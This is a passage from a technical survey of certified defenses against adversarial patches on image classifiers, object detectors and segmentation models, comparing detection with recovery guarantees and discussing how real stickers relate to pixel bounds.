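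For this to work, Zhou and colleagues had to change PatchCleanser's last step, which returns the most common label without a further check. CrossCert raises an alert whenever PatchCleanser reaches that step. It also applies the second round of masking to every mask, not just those that produce a minority label. On an image with a recovery certificate, the mask that covers the patch always passes the test, so PatchCleanser never reaches the last step and a patch can't trigger this alert.

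In the same test, 57.8% of images had a recovery certificate from PatchCleanser, but only 39.5% had the unwavering guarantee. An attacker might therefore still be able to cause an alert on almost a third of the images whose label is safe. The voting defense seems to be the main limit, because an image needs certificates from both defenses to qualify, and in a later test the voting defense certified only 41.2% of images by itself. The 44.68% figure in the last section was for patches covering 1% of the image.

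### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

All these certificates start from a clean image, but a deployed system has an input x̂ that may already contain a patch.

A certificate for x̂ can still be useful. If x̂ is x with a patch on it, then replacing the contents of the same square turns x̂ back into x, so the clean image is one of the patched versions of x̂. If the defender can prove that every patched version of x̂ gets the same label as x̂, then x̂ must have the label that the clean image would get. That label could still be wrong, because the system may misclassify the clean image.

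When a patch changes the classifier's label, PatchCleanser and PatchCURE may still recover the correct one, but they can't certify that they have. Without the true label, the natural test is whether every prediction with two masks matches the prediction for the full input. Suppose the clean image x has a certificate, and a patch turns it into an image x̂ with f(x̂) ≠ f(x). One of the masks covers the patch and restores the prediction f(x), which doesn't match f(x̂), so x̂ fails the test. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens with every patch that changes the classifier's label on a certified image.

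Using more masks for every input doesn't solve the problem by itself. To certify an input that already has one patch, the defender has to consider adding another, so some of the images to check have two patches. MRCert therefore uses different tests depending on how many patches the input seems to have:

- If the label for the full input stays the same under any two masks, MRCert treats the input as unpatched and returns that label. It issues a certificate if the label also stays the same under any three.
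- Otherwise, it looks for a single mask that gives a label which stays the same when any two more masks are added. If it finds one, it treats the input as having one patch and returns that label. It issues a certificate if there is a mask whose label also survives any three more.
- If both tests fail, it treats the input as having two or more patches. It tries to recover a label but doesn't issue a certificate.

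If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert guarantees that every version of that image with one patch will get both the correct label and a certificate. With 36 masks, there would be 66,711 combinations of up to four, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser. MRCert builds on PatchCURE's faster design. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

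Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image area. Among the inputs that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. With 32 by 32 patches, MRCert's share fell to 24.8%.

Certifying patched inputs weakens the ordinary guarantee. The table compares the two defenses on clean ImageNet images. The last column gives the share for which every patched version would also get a certificate.

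| Defense | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Patched versions certified too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 × 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 × 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 × 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

PatchCURE also labeled more of the attacked photographs correctly, 62.2% compared with MRCert's 49.0% for the larger patches. MRCert is therefore the better choice only if the system treats certified labels differently from uncertified ones. For example, a car might obey a certified sign immediately but slow down while it waits for a better view of an uncertified one.

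### When is an alert better than a recovered label?

An operator should generally prefer recovery if nobody can respond to an alert in time, or if the alert itself would help the attacker. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an unstaffed counter that compares travelers' faces with their passport photographs. If every suspicious image sends a traveler to staff, an attacker can cause long queues with a few stickers.

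An alert is better when somebody can check the image and a wrong label would do more harm than a delay. PatchCleanser always returns an answer, even for the 37.9% of ImageNet images it cannot certify, and it mislabels 16.1% of clean photographs without warning. The agreement rule from the last section accepted a wrong label without an alert on only 6.6% of clean photographs, though it raised an alert on another 24.1%. The two methods were tested on different networks, but the agreement rule is safer at a staffed checkpoint.

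Operators who want to know whether they are under attack also have a reason to want alerts, because a recovery system that worked perfectly would leave no sign of a patch.

The obvious compromise is to return PatchCleanser's label and also raise an alert if the first round of masking produces a disagreement. This needs no extra predictions. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, PatchCleanser recovers labels only after such a disagreement, so the alert would accompany both correct and incorrect recoveries. A car could respond to the alert by slowing down or keeping a copy of the image, but couldn't use it to decide whether to trust the recovered label.

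## Is detecting a patch fundamentally easier than resisting it?

Masking defenses certify more images for detection than for recovery, and detection needs far fewer predictions. The gap could come from weak recovery algorithms, or recovery could be a harder problem. The main theoretical result is about attacks that change every pixel slightly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a defender who can detect attacks up to a certain size can also classify correctly under attacks half that size.

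### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on a clean image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly without raising an alert and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or raises an alert. The distance between two images can be, for example, the largest change to any pixel. A classifier can't raise alerts, so it is robust only if it labels every image within ε of x correctly.

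Given a detector that is robust up to ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. It handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose x̂ is an attacked version of x, at most ε/2 away. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image x′ first, but then

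d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector never accepts an image this close to x with a wrong label, so the classifier returns the right one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector raises an alert whenever some image within ε/2 of the input gets a different label from the input. If x̂ is within ε of x, the image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the halfway image correctly. If the classifier mislabels x̂, the two labels differ and the detector raises an alert.

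Neither construction is practical, because each has to search through every image within ε/2 of the input. Tramèr considers this an intractable optimization problem for a neural network.

### Checking published detectors

Tramèr mainly used the result as a sanity check. His classifier needs much more computation than the detector but no more training data, and he argued that a lack of data seemed to be the limit on robust classifiers. If a detector's claimed performance implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, its designers have either made a major breakthrough or overestimated the detector.

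He applied this check to 14 published detectors. For each, he added the rates of false alerts, missed attacks and ordinary misclassifications to get an upper limit on its failure rate. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their detector had at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. This implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the state of the art.

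One of them, by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), was supposed to work on MNIST at a distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often substitute a real image of another digit.

The check can't prove that a claim is false. But most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

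Certified results on CIFAR-10 fit the factor of two well. Of the certified classifiers Tramèr considered, the best guaranteed the right label for 39% of images when each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of its range. A certified detector achieved 37% with changes of up to 8/255.

### Counting patches instead of pixels

Tramèr left the question open for patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which isn't a true distance. His proof needs two changes of size ε/2 to add up to a change of at most ε, but two patches in opposite corners don't add up to a single patch of twice the area.

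The proof does work if the distance between two images is the number of patches, meaning the smallest number of allowed squares that cover every pixel where they differ. The argument below derives from Tramèr's proof but does not appear in his paper.

Suppose a detector accepts a clean image x with the right label, and never accepts a version of x with one or two patches if the label is wrong. Given x̂, a copy of x with one patch, the defender searches all images that differ from x̂ by at most one patch and returns the label of any image the detector accepts. The clean image is one of these candidates, because restoring the original pixels changes only one patch. Every candidate differs from x by at most two patches, so any label the detector accepts is correct.

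*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) restates Tramèr's construction using sets of allowed changes instead of a distance, which also suits patches. The paper applies it to defenders who see the unlabelled, possibly attacked test inputs before choosing a model. Letting these defenders raise an alert can triple the attack size the theory covers, although the paper's method may fail to find a suitable model.

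Detecting two patches therefore implies recovering from one, but detecting one patch doesn't imply any recovery. For example, a site might have only two speed limit signs, 15 and 40, whose images are identical except for the digits, and a patch might be able to cover one digit. An attacker can change 15 to 45 by replacing the first digit, or 40 to 45 by replacing the second. A detector can raise an alert because no real sign says 45, but a recovery system can't be right in both cases, however much computation it uses. If the signs were 10 and 40, one patch could turn either into the other, and even detection would be impossible.

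Error-correcting codes have the same limits, as Tramèr points out. A code allows only certain messages, so a few errors are unlikely to turn one valid message into another. If any two valid messages differ in at least D places, the receiver can detect up to D − 1 errors, or correct up to (D − 1)/2, rounded down. Sending each bit three times gives D = 3, which is enough to detect two errors or correct one. The signs 15 and 40 have D = 2, so a reader can detect one changed digit but not correct it.

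### How masking shortens the search

Running this search directly would mean trying every way of filling every patch position, which is far too many. Masking avoids this because the defender only has to hide the attacker's pixels and check whether the classifier can still recognize what is left, without finding the original pixels.

To detect two patches with the agreement rule, the defender needs a set of masks that can hide any two patches at once. All pairs of masks from an ordinary covering set, including each mask paired with itself, form such a set. The detector can then certify a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair, which is also PatchCleanser's condition for recovering from one patch. So with the same classifier and masks, an image is certified for detecting two patches exactly when it is certified for recovering from one.

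PatchCleanser's second round of masking also closely resembles Tramèr's search. Each candidate is the input with one mask applied, and the algorithm accepts it if its predicted label stays the same under every second mask. With 36 masks, there are only 36 candidates, so the search takes seconds. A detector that doesn't use masks might not narrow the search to so few candidates, even if it could detect two patches.

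The same relationship holds for more patches. Detecting k patches requires correct labels under every combination of k masks, while *PatchCleanser* notes that recovering from them requires correct labels under every combination of 2k masks. The table applies this to the ImageNet results that Zhou and colleagues reported for PatchCURE and MRCert, which both used the same underlying network. They reported these as recovery results, but the masking conditions also guarantee detection.

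| Masks applied at once | Patches detected | Patches recovered from | Certified, 16 × 16 patches | Certified, 32 × 32 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 38.7% | 15.6% |

The three-mask figures may include a few images that qualified under MRCert's separate test for patched inputs. Three masks can also support a mixed guarantee, in which the system recovers from one patch and, if there are two, either returns the right label or raises an alert. Similarly, codes with D = 4 let a receiver correct one error and detect two.

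### The cost of alerts on clean images

The reduction from detection to recovery assumes that the detector accepts the clean image. If the detector raises an alert on that image, any candidate the search finds still has the right label, but a candidate may not exist.

Any claim that detection is easier must therefore account for false alerts. Tramèr does this by counting an alert on a clean image as an error. The certified accuracy reported for HiCert doesn't account for false alerts, so it can't be compared directly with certified accuracy for recovery.

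*PatchCleanser* includes a more direct comparison with Minority Reports on ImageNet, using the same masks for both and patches covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images for detection, while PatchCleanser certified 62.1% for recovery. But when Minority Reports had to avoid most false alerts, so that its clean accuracy was about the same as PatchCleanser's, around 84%, both certified about 60%.

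Even a detector that accepts almost every clean image can raise alerts too easily. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, a method tested on MNIST against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made it raise an alert.

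They propose counting alerts on small changes as errors too. Suppose this applies to changes of up to αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For problems with two labels, they show how to turn a classifier into a detector for attacks of size ε whose error rate is no higher than the classifier's under attacks of size

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε},

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If only alerts on clean images count as errors, α is 0 and the classifier has to withstand attacks half as large as the detector does, as in Tramèr's result. If α is 0.5, they have to be three quarters as large. If every alert counts, α is 1 and detection has no advantage.

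Patch certificates normally count any alert on a patched image as a success, even if the patch is a harmless advertisement. An operator who also wants to avoid alerts on harmless patches needs something like CrossCert's unwavering guarantee, which is at least as hard to achieve as recovery.

### What the bounded region contributes

Confining the attacker to a small region gives the defender a short list of possible locations for the attack, one for each mask. It doesn't explain why detection is easier than recovery, because the factor of two applies to faint changes to the whole image as well as to patches.

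If the attacker may have changed every pixel slightly, hiding part of the image leaves the changes everywhere else, and hiding all of it leaves nothing to classify. The defender would have to consider the possible changes to each pixel, and there are far too many combinations to try.

Recovery is harder than detection because the defender doesn't know where the patch is. If the location were known, one mask would be enough, and recovery would be no harder than detection. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) finds a similar difference for an attacker who can change a network's internal features only along randomly chosen directions. According to Chen and colleagues, classifiers that must always answer are provably vulnerable to this attacker, but those that can decline may be able to resist. In experiments, the protection weakened as the number of available directions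 grew, and a stricter threshold improved robustness but made the system decline more often.

The list of hypotheses also becomes less useful as patches grow in number or size. More patches mean many more mask combinations to check, and each additional mask can hide more of the object. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor their voting defense could certify any 224 by 224 image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover only about 9% of the image.

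## Do the guarantees extend to object detection and segmentation?

Most of the certificates described so far are for models that return one label per image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with its own label, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. Researchers have certified both kinds of model against patches, but the guarantees are weaker or cover a smaller share of the output.

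An attacker can try to remove one of an object detector's boxes, move or stretch it, change its label, or add a box where there is no object. Certified defenses have concentrated on hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them.

The agreement rule doesn't transfer well to lists of boxes. In a street scene, a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide a distant car, whose box then disappears from the list for that masked copy. A system that treated every such difference as an attack would raise alerts on most clean images.

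Small objects also limit what any defense can guarantee. If an attacker covers a distant pedestrian with a patch that shows the road behind them, the image is identical to a clean photograph of an empty road. No defense can restore the pedestrian, and one that raised an alert would also have to raise it for the clean photograph. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that 47.2% of the objects in COCO and 9.7% of those in PASCAL VOC take up less than 1% of the image, which is the patch size in its main tests.

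### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* combines an ordinary object detector, such as YOLOv4, with a robust check for the presence of objects. The check uses BagNet-33, the network with small receptive fields that PatchGuard++ also uses. It slides a window over the feature grid and classifies each position as an object type or as background. It then adds up the evidence from overlapping windows, ignoring object type, and keeps only the locations where the total exceeds a threshold, which gives a map of where something seems to be.

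DetectorGuard compares the map with the ordinary detector's boxes. If a large cluster of evidence lies outside all the boxes, the ordinary detector has probably missed an object, and DetectorGuard raises an alert. If there is a box but no evidence on the map, DetectorGuard accepts the box, so the map can miss many objects without causing false alerts. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised a false alert on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images.

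To certify an object, the defender goes through every patch position and sets all the evidence that the patch could affect to zero. The check never counts negative evidence, so an attacker can't reduce the evidence any further. If the remaining evidence still forms a cluster inside the object's true box for every position, the attacker can't hide the object without triggering an alert.

The guarantee is that either a box will cover part of the object or the system will raise an alert. The box may have the wrong label and size. If an attacker got the ordinary detector to return one false box around the whole image, that box would account for all the evidence and suppress the alert. The certificate would still hold, because the box covers the object.

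Even this guarantee covers few objects. Against patches covering 0.6% of the image, DetectorGuard certified 24.6% of VOC objects when the patch was far from the object and 7.5% when it was on top of it. Simulating an ordinary detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised these figures only to 28.6% and 8.3%, so the robust check is the main limit.

### Masks for a patch of unknown size

ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary object detector on masked copies of the image and needs no robust classifier. To make the copies, it draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k evenly spaced horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out each side in turn, which produces two copies. This gives 4k masked copies, or 120 at the default setting of k = 30.

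If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of the line, so one of the line's two masks hides the patch completely. This is true for any patch size or shape, as long as at least one line misses the patch. ObjectSeeker can therefore use the same masks for every patch, while PatchCleanser has to choose its masks for a particular patch size. The defender still has to specify a size and shape to calculate a certificate, because nobody can certify a defense against an unlimited patch.

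However, these masks hide much more than the patch. Suppose an object measures 200 by 200 pixels and has a 60 by 60 patch at its center. A square mask that just covered the patch would leave 91% of the object visible. A mask that hides everything on one side of a line can leave at most the strip between the patch and the edge of the object visible. That strip is 70 pixels wide, or 35% of the object. But if the patch is next to the object and a line runs between them, one mask hides the patch and leaves the whole object visible.

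### Combining the boxes

ObjectSeeker pools the boxes from all the masked images. On a clean image, dozens of them may show the same motorbike, some around all of it and others around only the front half. To remove these duplicates, ObjectSeeker compares each box m from a masked image with each box b from the full image. It calculates the share of m that lies inside b,

|m ∩ b| / |m|,

where |m| is the area of m. This share counts as zero if the two labels differ. ObjectSeeker discards m if the share exceeds a threshold τ, set to 0.6. It then merges any remaining boxes that overlap heavily and returns them along with the boxes from the full image.

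If a patch hides the motorbike in the full image, no box in it matches those from the masked images, so ObjectSeeker keeps them. An attacker who knows this could try to make ObjectSeeker discard them by creating a false box in the full image. Xiang and colleagues prove that such a box would have to cover part of the motorbike.

Let g be the object's true box, and let m be a box with the right label from a masked image in which the patch is hidden. If some box b causes ObjectSeeker to discard m, more than τ|m| of m's area lies inside b. The part of m outside the object has an area of |m \ g|, so at most that much of the shared area can miss the object. Box b therefore covers more than

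(τ|m| − |m \ g|) / |g|

of the object. For example, if g has an area of 10,000 pixels and m covers 4,000 of them and nothing else, b must cover more than 24% of the object. It must also have the right label. If ObjectSeeker keeps m instead, m covers at least as much, and merging it with other boxes can only enlarge it.

For every patch position, the certificate requires a mask that hides the patch and produces a box m for which the formula exceeds a chosen minimum, T.

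### How many objects have a certificate?

The table shows certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that have a certificate, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. Both defenses used the object detector YOLOR, with confidence thresholds set so that it found 80% of objects in clean images from VOC and KITTI (driving scenes) and 60% in those from COCO. "Close" means the patch is within about 10% of the image's width and height from the object, and "over" means at least part of the patch lies inside the object's box.

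| Dataset | Defense | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

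ObjectSeeker certified more objects in every case, even though its certificates also guarantee a box with the right label. An attacker who can choose any position will put the patch on the object. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all positions together was the same as for patches over the object. The last column is therefore the one to compare with certificates for classifiers, which normally allow the patch anywhere. The other columns matter when the attacker can reach a wall or a billboard but not the object itself.

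These figures use T = 0, so an object counts as certified even if the guaranteed box covers only a tiny part of it. That is why certified recall on KITTI could reach 82.3% although the detector found only 80% of the objects on clean images, where a box has to be reasonably accurate to count. Averaged over a range of stricter values of T, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches over the object.

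The same masks worked for different patch shapes. On VOC, certified recall for patches over the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% when the researchers replaced the square patch with rectangles of the same area, up to 16 times as long as they were wide. Certified recall against far and close patches barely changed, even when the patch covered 10% of the image.

They also tried pairs of masks against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, certified recall was 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% for the three positions. They checked only one in 2,500 combinations of patch positions, so these figures are estimates, not proofs.

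ObjectSeeker reduced accuracy only slightly on clean images. With YOLOR, average precision on VOC fell from 94.3% to 92.9%. But it is slow because it runs the detector 121 times per image. Using ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors reduced the time to 40 milliseconds. DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as an ordinary detector on a single processor, and it certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when both were limited to less than about 20 times the computation of an ordinary detector.

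### What an attacker can still do

| Attack | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Certifies a box over part of it, or an alert | Certifies a box over part of it |
| Change its label | No certificate | Certifies that one box has the right label, but other boxes may not |
| Shift or stretch its box | No certificate | A variant certifies box accuracy, but only for far patches |
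| Invent an object | No certificate | No certificate |

ObjectSeeker never raises alerts, but this doesn't by itself make its recovery guarantee stronger than a detection guarantee. Xiang and colleagues point out that recovery is no harder to certify than detection when the certificate doesn't guarantee box accuracy. Whenever a detection system would raise an alert, a recovery system could return one box for each possible label, all covering the entire image. One of them would have the right label and cover the object, so the certificate would hold, although the output would be useless.

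Their variant for far patches avoids this by requiring the box to match the object as closely as ordinary object detection tests do. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects. The team considers the same guarantee much harder to achieve for patches close to or over the object.

Neither defense certifies that a patch can't make the detector report nonexistent objects, which could cause a car to brake unnecessarily. ObjectSeeker may make this attack easier, because a confident false box in any of the 120 masked images can end up in the output. *DetectorGuard* suggests running a robust classifier on the contents of each box and discarding the boxes it classifies as background, but presents this as an empirical defense.

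DetectorGuard argues that hiding attacks matter most, since a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. That is reasonable for obstacles but not for traffic signs, where the label determines what the car should do. For signs, the paper suggests passing the contents of the detected bounding box to a certified classifier. This would protect the label only if the box still contained enough of the sign, which DetectorGuard doesn't guarantee.

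### Certifying each pixel

Segmentation creates a different problem for masking, because the model has to label the pixels under the mask too. The model tends to label a plain black mask as an object in the scene, often a wall. Demasked Smoothing, Yatsura and colleagues' defense, therefore uses an inpainting network to fill in the masked area before segmenting the image. On 200 images from ADE20K, a set of scenes with 150 label types, inpainting raised the share of pixels certified for detection from 21.2% to 62.9%.

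The proof still holds after repainting because the inpainting network receives only the unmasked pixels. If the mask covers the patch, the repainted image is the same as it would be without an attack, and so are its labels.

To detect a patch, the defense uses masks that are columns running the full height of the image and at least as wide as the patch. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defense applies the agreement rule to each pixel separately, raising an alert if the pixel's label in the original image differs from its label in any repainted one.

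For recovery, the defense chooses each pixel's label by a vote across the repainted images, so the patch must affect only a minority of them. Yatsura and colleagues ensure this by reversing the masks. They divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and make five versions, each showing only every fifth column, and the inpainting network fills in the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighboring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five give a pixel the same label on the clean image, at least three will still do so after an attack, and the vote can't change. In general, if a patch can affect T versions, the defense needs at least 2T + 1 versions.

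The next table gives the results for two segmentation models, BEiT-B on ADE20K and PSPNet on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for every pixel. Mean IoU measures accuracy on clean images. It is the overlap between the predicted and true areas for each label, divided by the total area they cover, then averaged over the labels.

| Goal | Patch size | Dataset | Mean IoU | Pixels certified and correct |
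|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | ADE20K | 53.1% | 63.6% |
| Detection | 1% | COCO-Stuff | 37.8% | 47.1% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | ADE20K | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | COCO-Stuff | 21.9% | 29.5% |

Certified detection leaves the model's output unchanged, so its mean IoU is the same as the undefended model's. Certified recovery roughly halved mean IoU on ADE20K, because the model had to label scenes that were about four-fifths repainted. Recovery also certified fewer pixels than detection, even though the patch it defended against was half the size.

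Detection produces false alerts. Yatsura and colleagues report a false alert ratio of 20.0% on ADE20K and describe it as a share of the correctly labelled pixels. Their numbers fit a share of all pixels better, because the false alert ratio and the certified share add up to 83.6% whether the masks are columns or rows. As a share of correctly labelled pixels, the ratio would be about 24%. Ignoring small or scattered groups of flagged pixels would reduce the number of alerts, but the certificate wouldn't cover the ignored pixels.

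The share of certified pixels makes the guarantee look broader than it is, because large areas such as sky and road dominate the count. If every class counts equally, the certified share on ADE20K falls to 32.6% for detection and 13.0% for recovery. In one comparison, an adapted version of strip voting labeled most scenes largely as "wall". Its mean IoU was only 0.42%, yet 28.0% of its pixels were both correct and certified, because walls are common in the dataset.

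### Several labels for one image

Some classifiers list the objects in an image without locating them. *PatchDEMUX* certifies these classifiers by splitting the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a dog. It applies a certified defense for single-label classifiers, in this case PatchCleanser, to each question. One run of the classifier produces the answers to all the questions for a given masked image, so adding labels barely increases the computation.

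The certificates for individual questions set lower limits on precision, the share of returned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true labels that the classifier returns. Suppose there are 80 possible labels and an image contains a person, a car and a dog. The defense certifies "yes" for the person and the car, and "no" for 75 of the 77 absent objects. At worst, a patch can remove "dog" and add false labels for the two absent objects without certificates. Precision is then at least 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, and recall at least 2/3.

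This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one patch can exploit every uncertified answer at once. But a patch might have to be on the left of the image to remove "dog" and on the right to add "bicycle". The paper therefore has a second procedure for attackers with a single patch, which gives tighter limits by taking the vulnerable positions into account.

The table shows average precision, which combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds.

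| Dataset | Undefended, clean | PatchDEMUX, clean | PatchDEMUX, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

These figures account for invented objects as well as hidden ones, unlike the certificates for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. The guarantee is easier to give because it covers only whether an object is present. It doesn't cover the object's location, which a car would need to steer around it.

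## What happens when the real patch does not fit the assumed bound?

A certificate against patches usually rests on four assumptions: the patch is no larger than a stated size, it fits inside a square, there is only one, and the pixels outside it are unchanged. An attacker who makes a physical patch can violate any of these. If one is violated, the proof no longer applies, though the defense may still stop the attack.

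### Larger patches

The 36 masks described earlier, each 64 pixels wide, can hide a patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels at any position. A 33 by 33 patch fits under a mask at about 96% of its positions, a 40 by 40 patch at about 66%, and a patch more than 64 pixels wide at none. Because the attacker picks the position, the guarantee fails at 33 pixels. In practice, though, a patch one pixel too wide would leave only a thin strip uncovered by the nearest mask, and that strip may not be enough to change the label.

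A defender can instead build the masks for a larger patch, but those masks hide more of the image, so fewer images can be certified. The table shows this for ImageNet. The figures for the agreement rule and HiCert (with τ = 0.8) come from Zhou and colleagues. The recovery figures come from *PatchCleanser*, which used a different network.

| Assumed patch | Share of image | Agreement rule: certified / false alerts | HiCert: certified / false alerts | PatchCleanser: certified recovery |
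|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 71.7% / 13% | 82.1% / 45% | – |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 69.3% / 16% | 82.0% / 49% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | – | – | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | about 47% / 43% | at least 74% / about 74% | 20.5% |

Zhou and colleagues give the results for the largest patches only as a fraction of those for 16 by 16 patches, so the detection figures in the last row are approximate. The false alert ratios follow from the certified accuracies. HiCert's ratios follow from PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy, because HiCert raises no alert on a correctly labelled image exactly when PatchGuard++ would certify that image at the same threshold.

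Zhou and colleagues conclude that HiCert is less sensitive to patch size than competing methods. Its certified accuracy falls by less than a tenth as the patch's area grows 49-fold. But it achieves this by raising an alert on about three quarters of the clean images that the network labels correctly.

Enlarging the patch from 16 to 32 pixels reduced the agreement rule's certified accuracy more on traffic signs than on other photographs. It fell by 7.9 points on the German signs in GTSRB, from 82.2% to 74.3%, and by 2.4 points on ImageNet.

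*PatchCleanser* advises defenders to overestimate the patch's size. When its masks were built for a patch with four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy still exceeded that of every earlier defense.

### From centimeters to pixels

These bounds are in pixels, but an attacker makes stickers in centimeters. Suppose somebody puts a 20 cm square sticker on a 75 cm square sign, and the car crops the image tightly around the sign before classifying it. The sticker fills (20/75)², or about 7%, of the crop. If the crop is 224 by 224 pixels, the sticker is about 60 pixels wide. The usual bound of 32 pixels corresponds to a sticker less than 11 cm wide.

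In the full camera frame, the same sticker is tiny. An object w meters wide at a distance of d meters spans about

F × w / d

pixels, where F is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree horizontal field of view, F is about 1,660. At 20 meters, the sticker is 17 pixels wide and fills about 0.01% of the frame. At 5 meters, it is 67 pixels wide and fills 0.2%. Its share of the crop stays at 7% throughout, because the sign and the sticker grow together.

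A bound of "2% of the image" could be very generous or far too small, depending on whether "the image" means the full frame or the crop around the sign. For reading a sign, the share of the crop is more useful because it shows how much of the sign remains visible.

The certificate can also overestimate the attacker. At 20 meters, the camera records the sticker with fewer than 300 pixels, and the software enlarges these to about 3,600 in the crop. The proof covers an attacker who can set all 3,600 independently, which nobody can do with a real sticker. *AdvScene* (2026) makes a related point about testing attacks, that a patch's pattern is fixed once it is in place, but its effect depends on the distance, viewpoint and surroundings.

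### Other shapes

A certificate against a square holds for any shape that fits inside it, but the square may have to be much larger than the patch. If the attacker turns the 20 cm sticker by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it is 28 cm wide and covers 14% of the sign. A strip of 5 by 100 pixels covers only 1% of a 224 by 224 image, but the smallest upright square that contains it covers 20%.

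Chiang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to resist square patches also resists other shapes with the same number of pixels. They recalculated the certificates for each shape, so the test measures whether the training carries over. A certificate for a square doesn't cover a line that extends outside the square. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Dataset and patch area | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
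|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 pixels | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST, 25 pixels | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

Chiang and colleagues call the transfer to other shapes surprisingly good, which is fair for compact shapes. On MNIST, however, a 25-pixel line, which nearly crosses the image, reduced certified accuracy by almost half. Certified accuracy was also poor for rectangles, partly because some had slightly more pixels than the square.

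*PatchCleanser* covers every rectangle of up to 1% of the image by building masks for six larger rectangles, chosen so that any such patch fits inside at least one of them. For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside a rectangle 12 pixels high and 83 wide. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these patches and 68.2% against a single 1% square. With six masks along each axis where the patch can move, the defense would need 156 masks instead of 36, and certifying recovery would take 12,246 predictions instead of 666.

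### Several patches

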